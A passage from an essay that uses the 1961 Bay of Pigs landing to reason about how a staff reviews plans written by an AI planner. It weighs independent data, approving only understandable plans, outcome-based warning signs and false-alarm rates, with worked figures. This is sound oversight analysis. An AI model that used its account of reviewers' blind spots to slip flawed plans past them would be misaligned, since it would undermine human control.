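Independent data protects against errors in a model that the planner and reviewer share. The CIA both planned the landing and estimated that about a quarter of Cubans would actively support a well-armed force that established a stronghold. The Joint Chiefs considered such support essential to final success, so their judgement rested partly on the planner's own figures. They did send three officers to inspect the exiles in Guatemala, but that was in late February, two weeks before Kennedy rejected the Trinidad plan. They had recommended an inspection only if it would not endanger secrecy.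 Harbour pilots and exiles may give the staff new information, but each person consulted might also leak the plan.

The staff can also follow the rule that Christiano's reply to Wentworth suggests and approve only plans simple enough to understand, but the coalition could then reject many good plans. Suppose an AI planner writes 100 plans, 5 of which have a fatal hidden dependency, and the rule excludes 56 sound plans and 4 of the flawed ones. If the sound plans would succeed 75 percent of the time and the flawed ones 10 percent, the 60 excluded plans would succeed about 71 percent of the time on average. The rule helps only if the simpler plans that replace them succeed more often than that.

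Finally, the staff can choose warning signs that depend on results rather than particular causes. It might decide that if less than 300 tonnes crosses the beaches on day 2, the main force will not sail. The sign works whether the cause is bad weather, a broken crane or something nobody imagined. In 1961, a landing meant to distract Castro's forces failed on two successive nights before Kennedy gave his final approval. Despite these warnings, the main landing went ahead.

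Acting on every warning would be a mistake too. If the staff watches 20 independent signs and each has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, a rule that cancels the landing at the first alarm would stop 33 percent of sound operations. Waiting for a second alarm lowers that to 6 percent, but by the time it comes, the ships may be too close to the beach to turn back.
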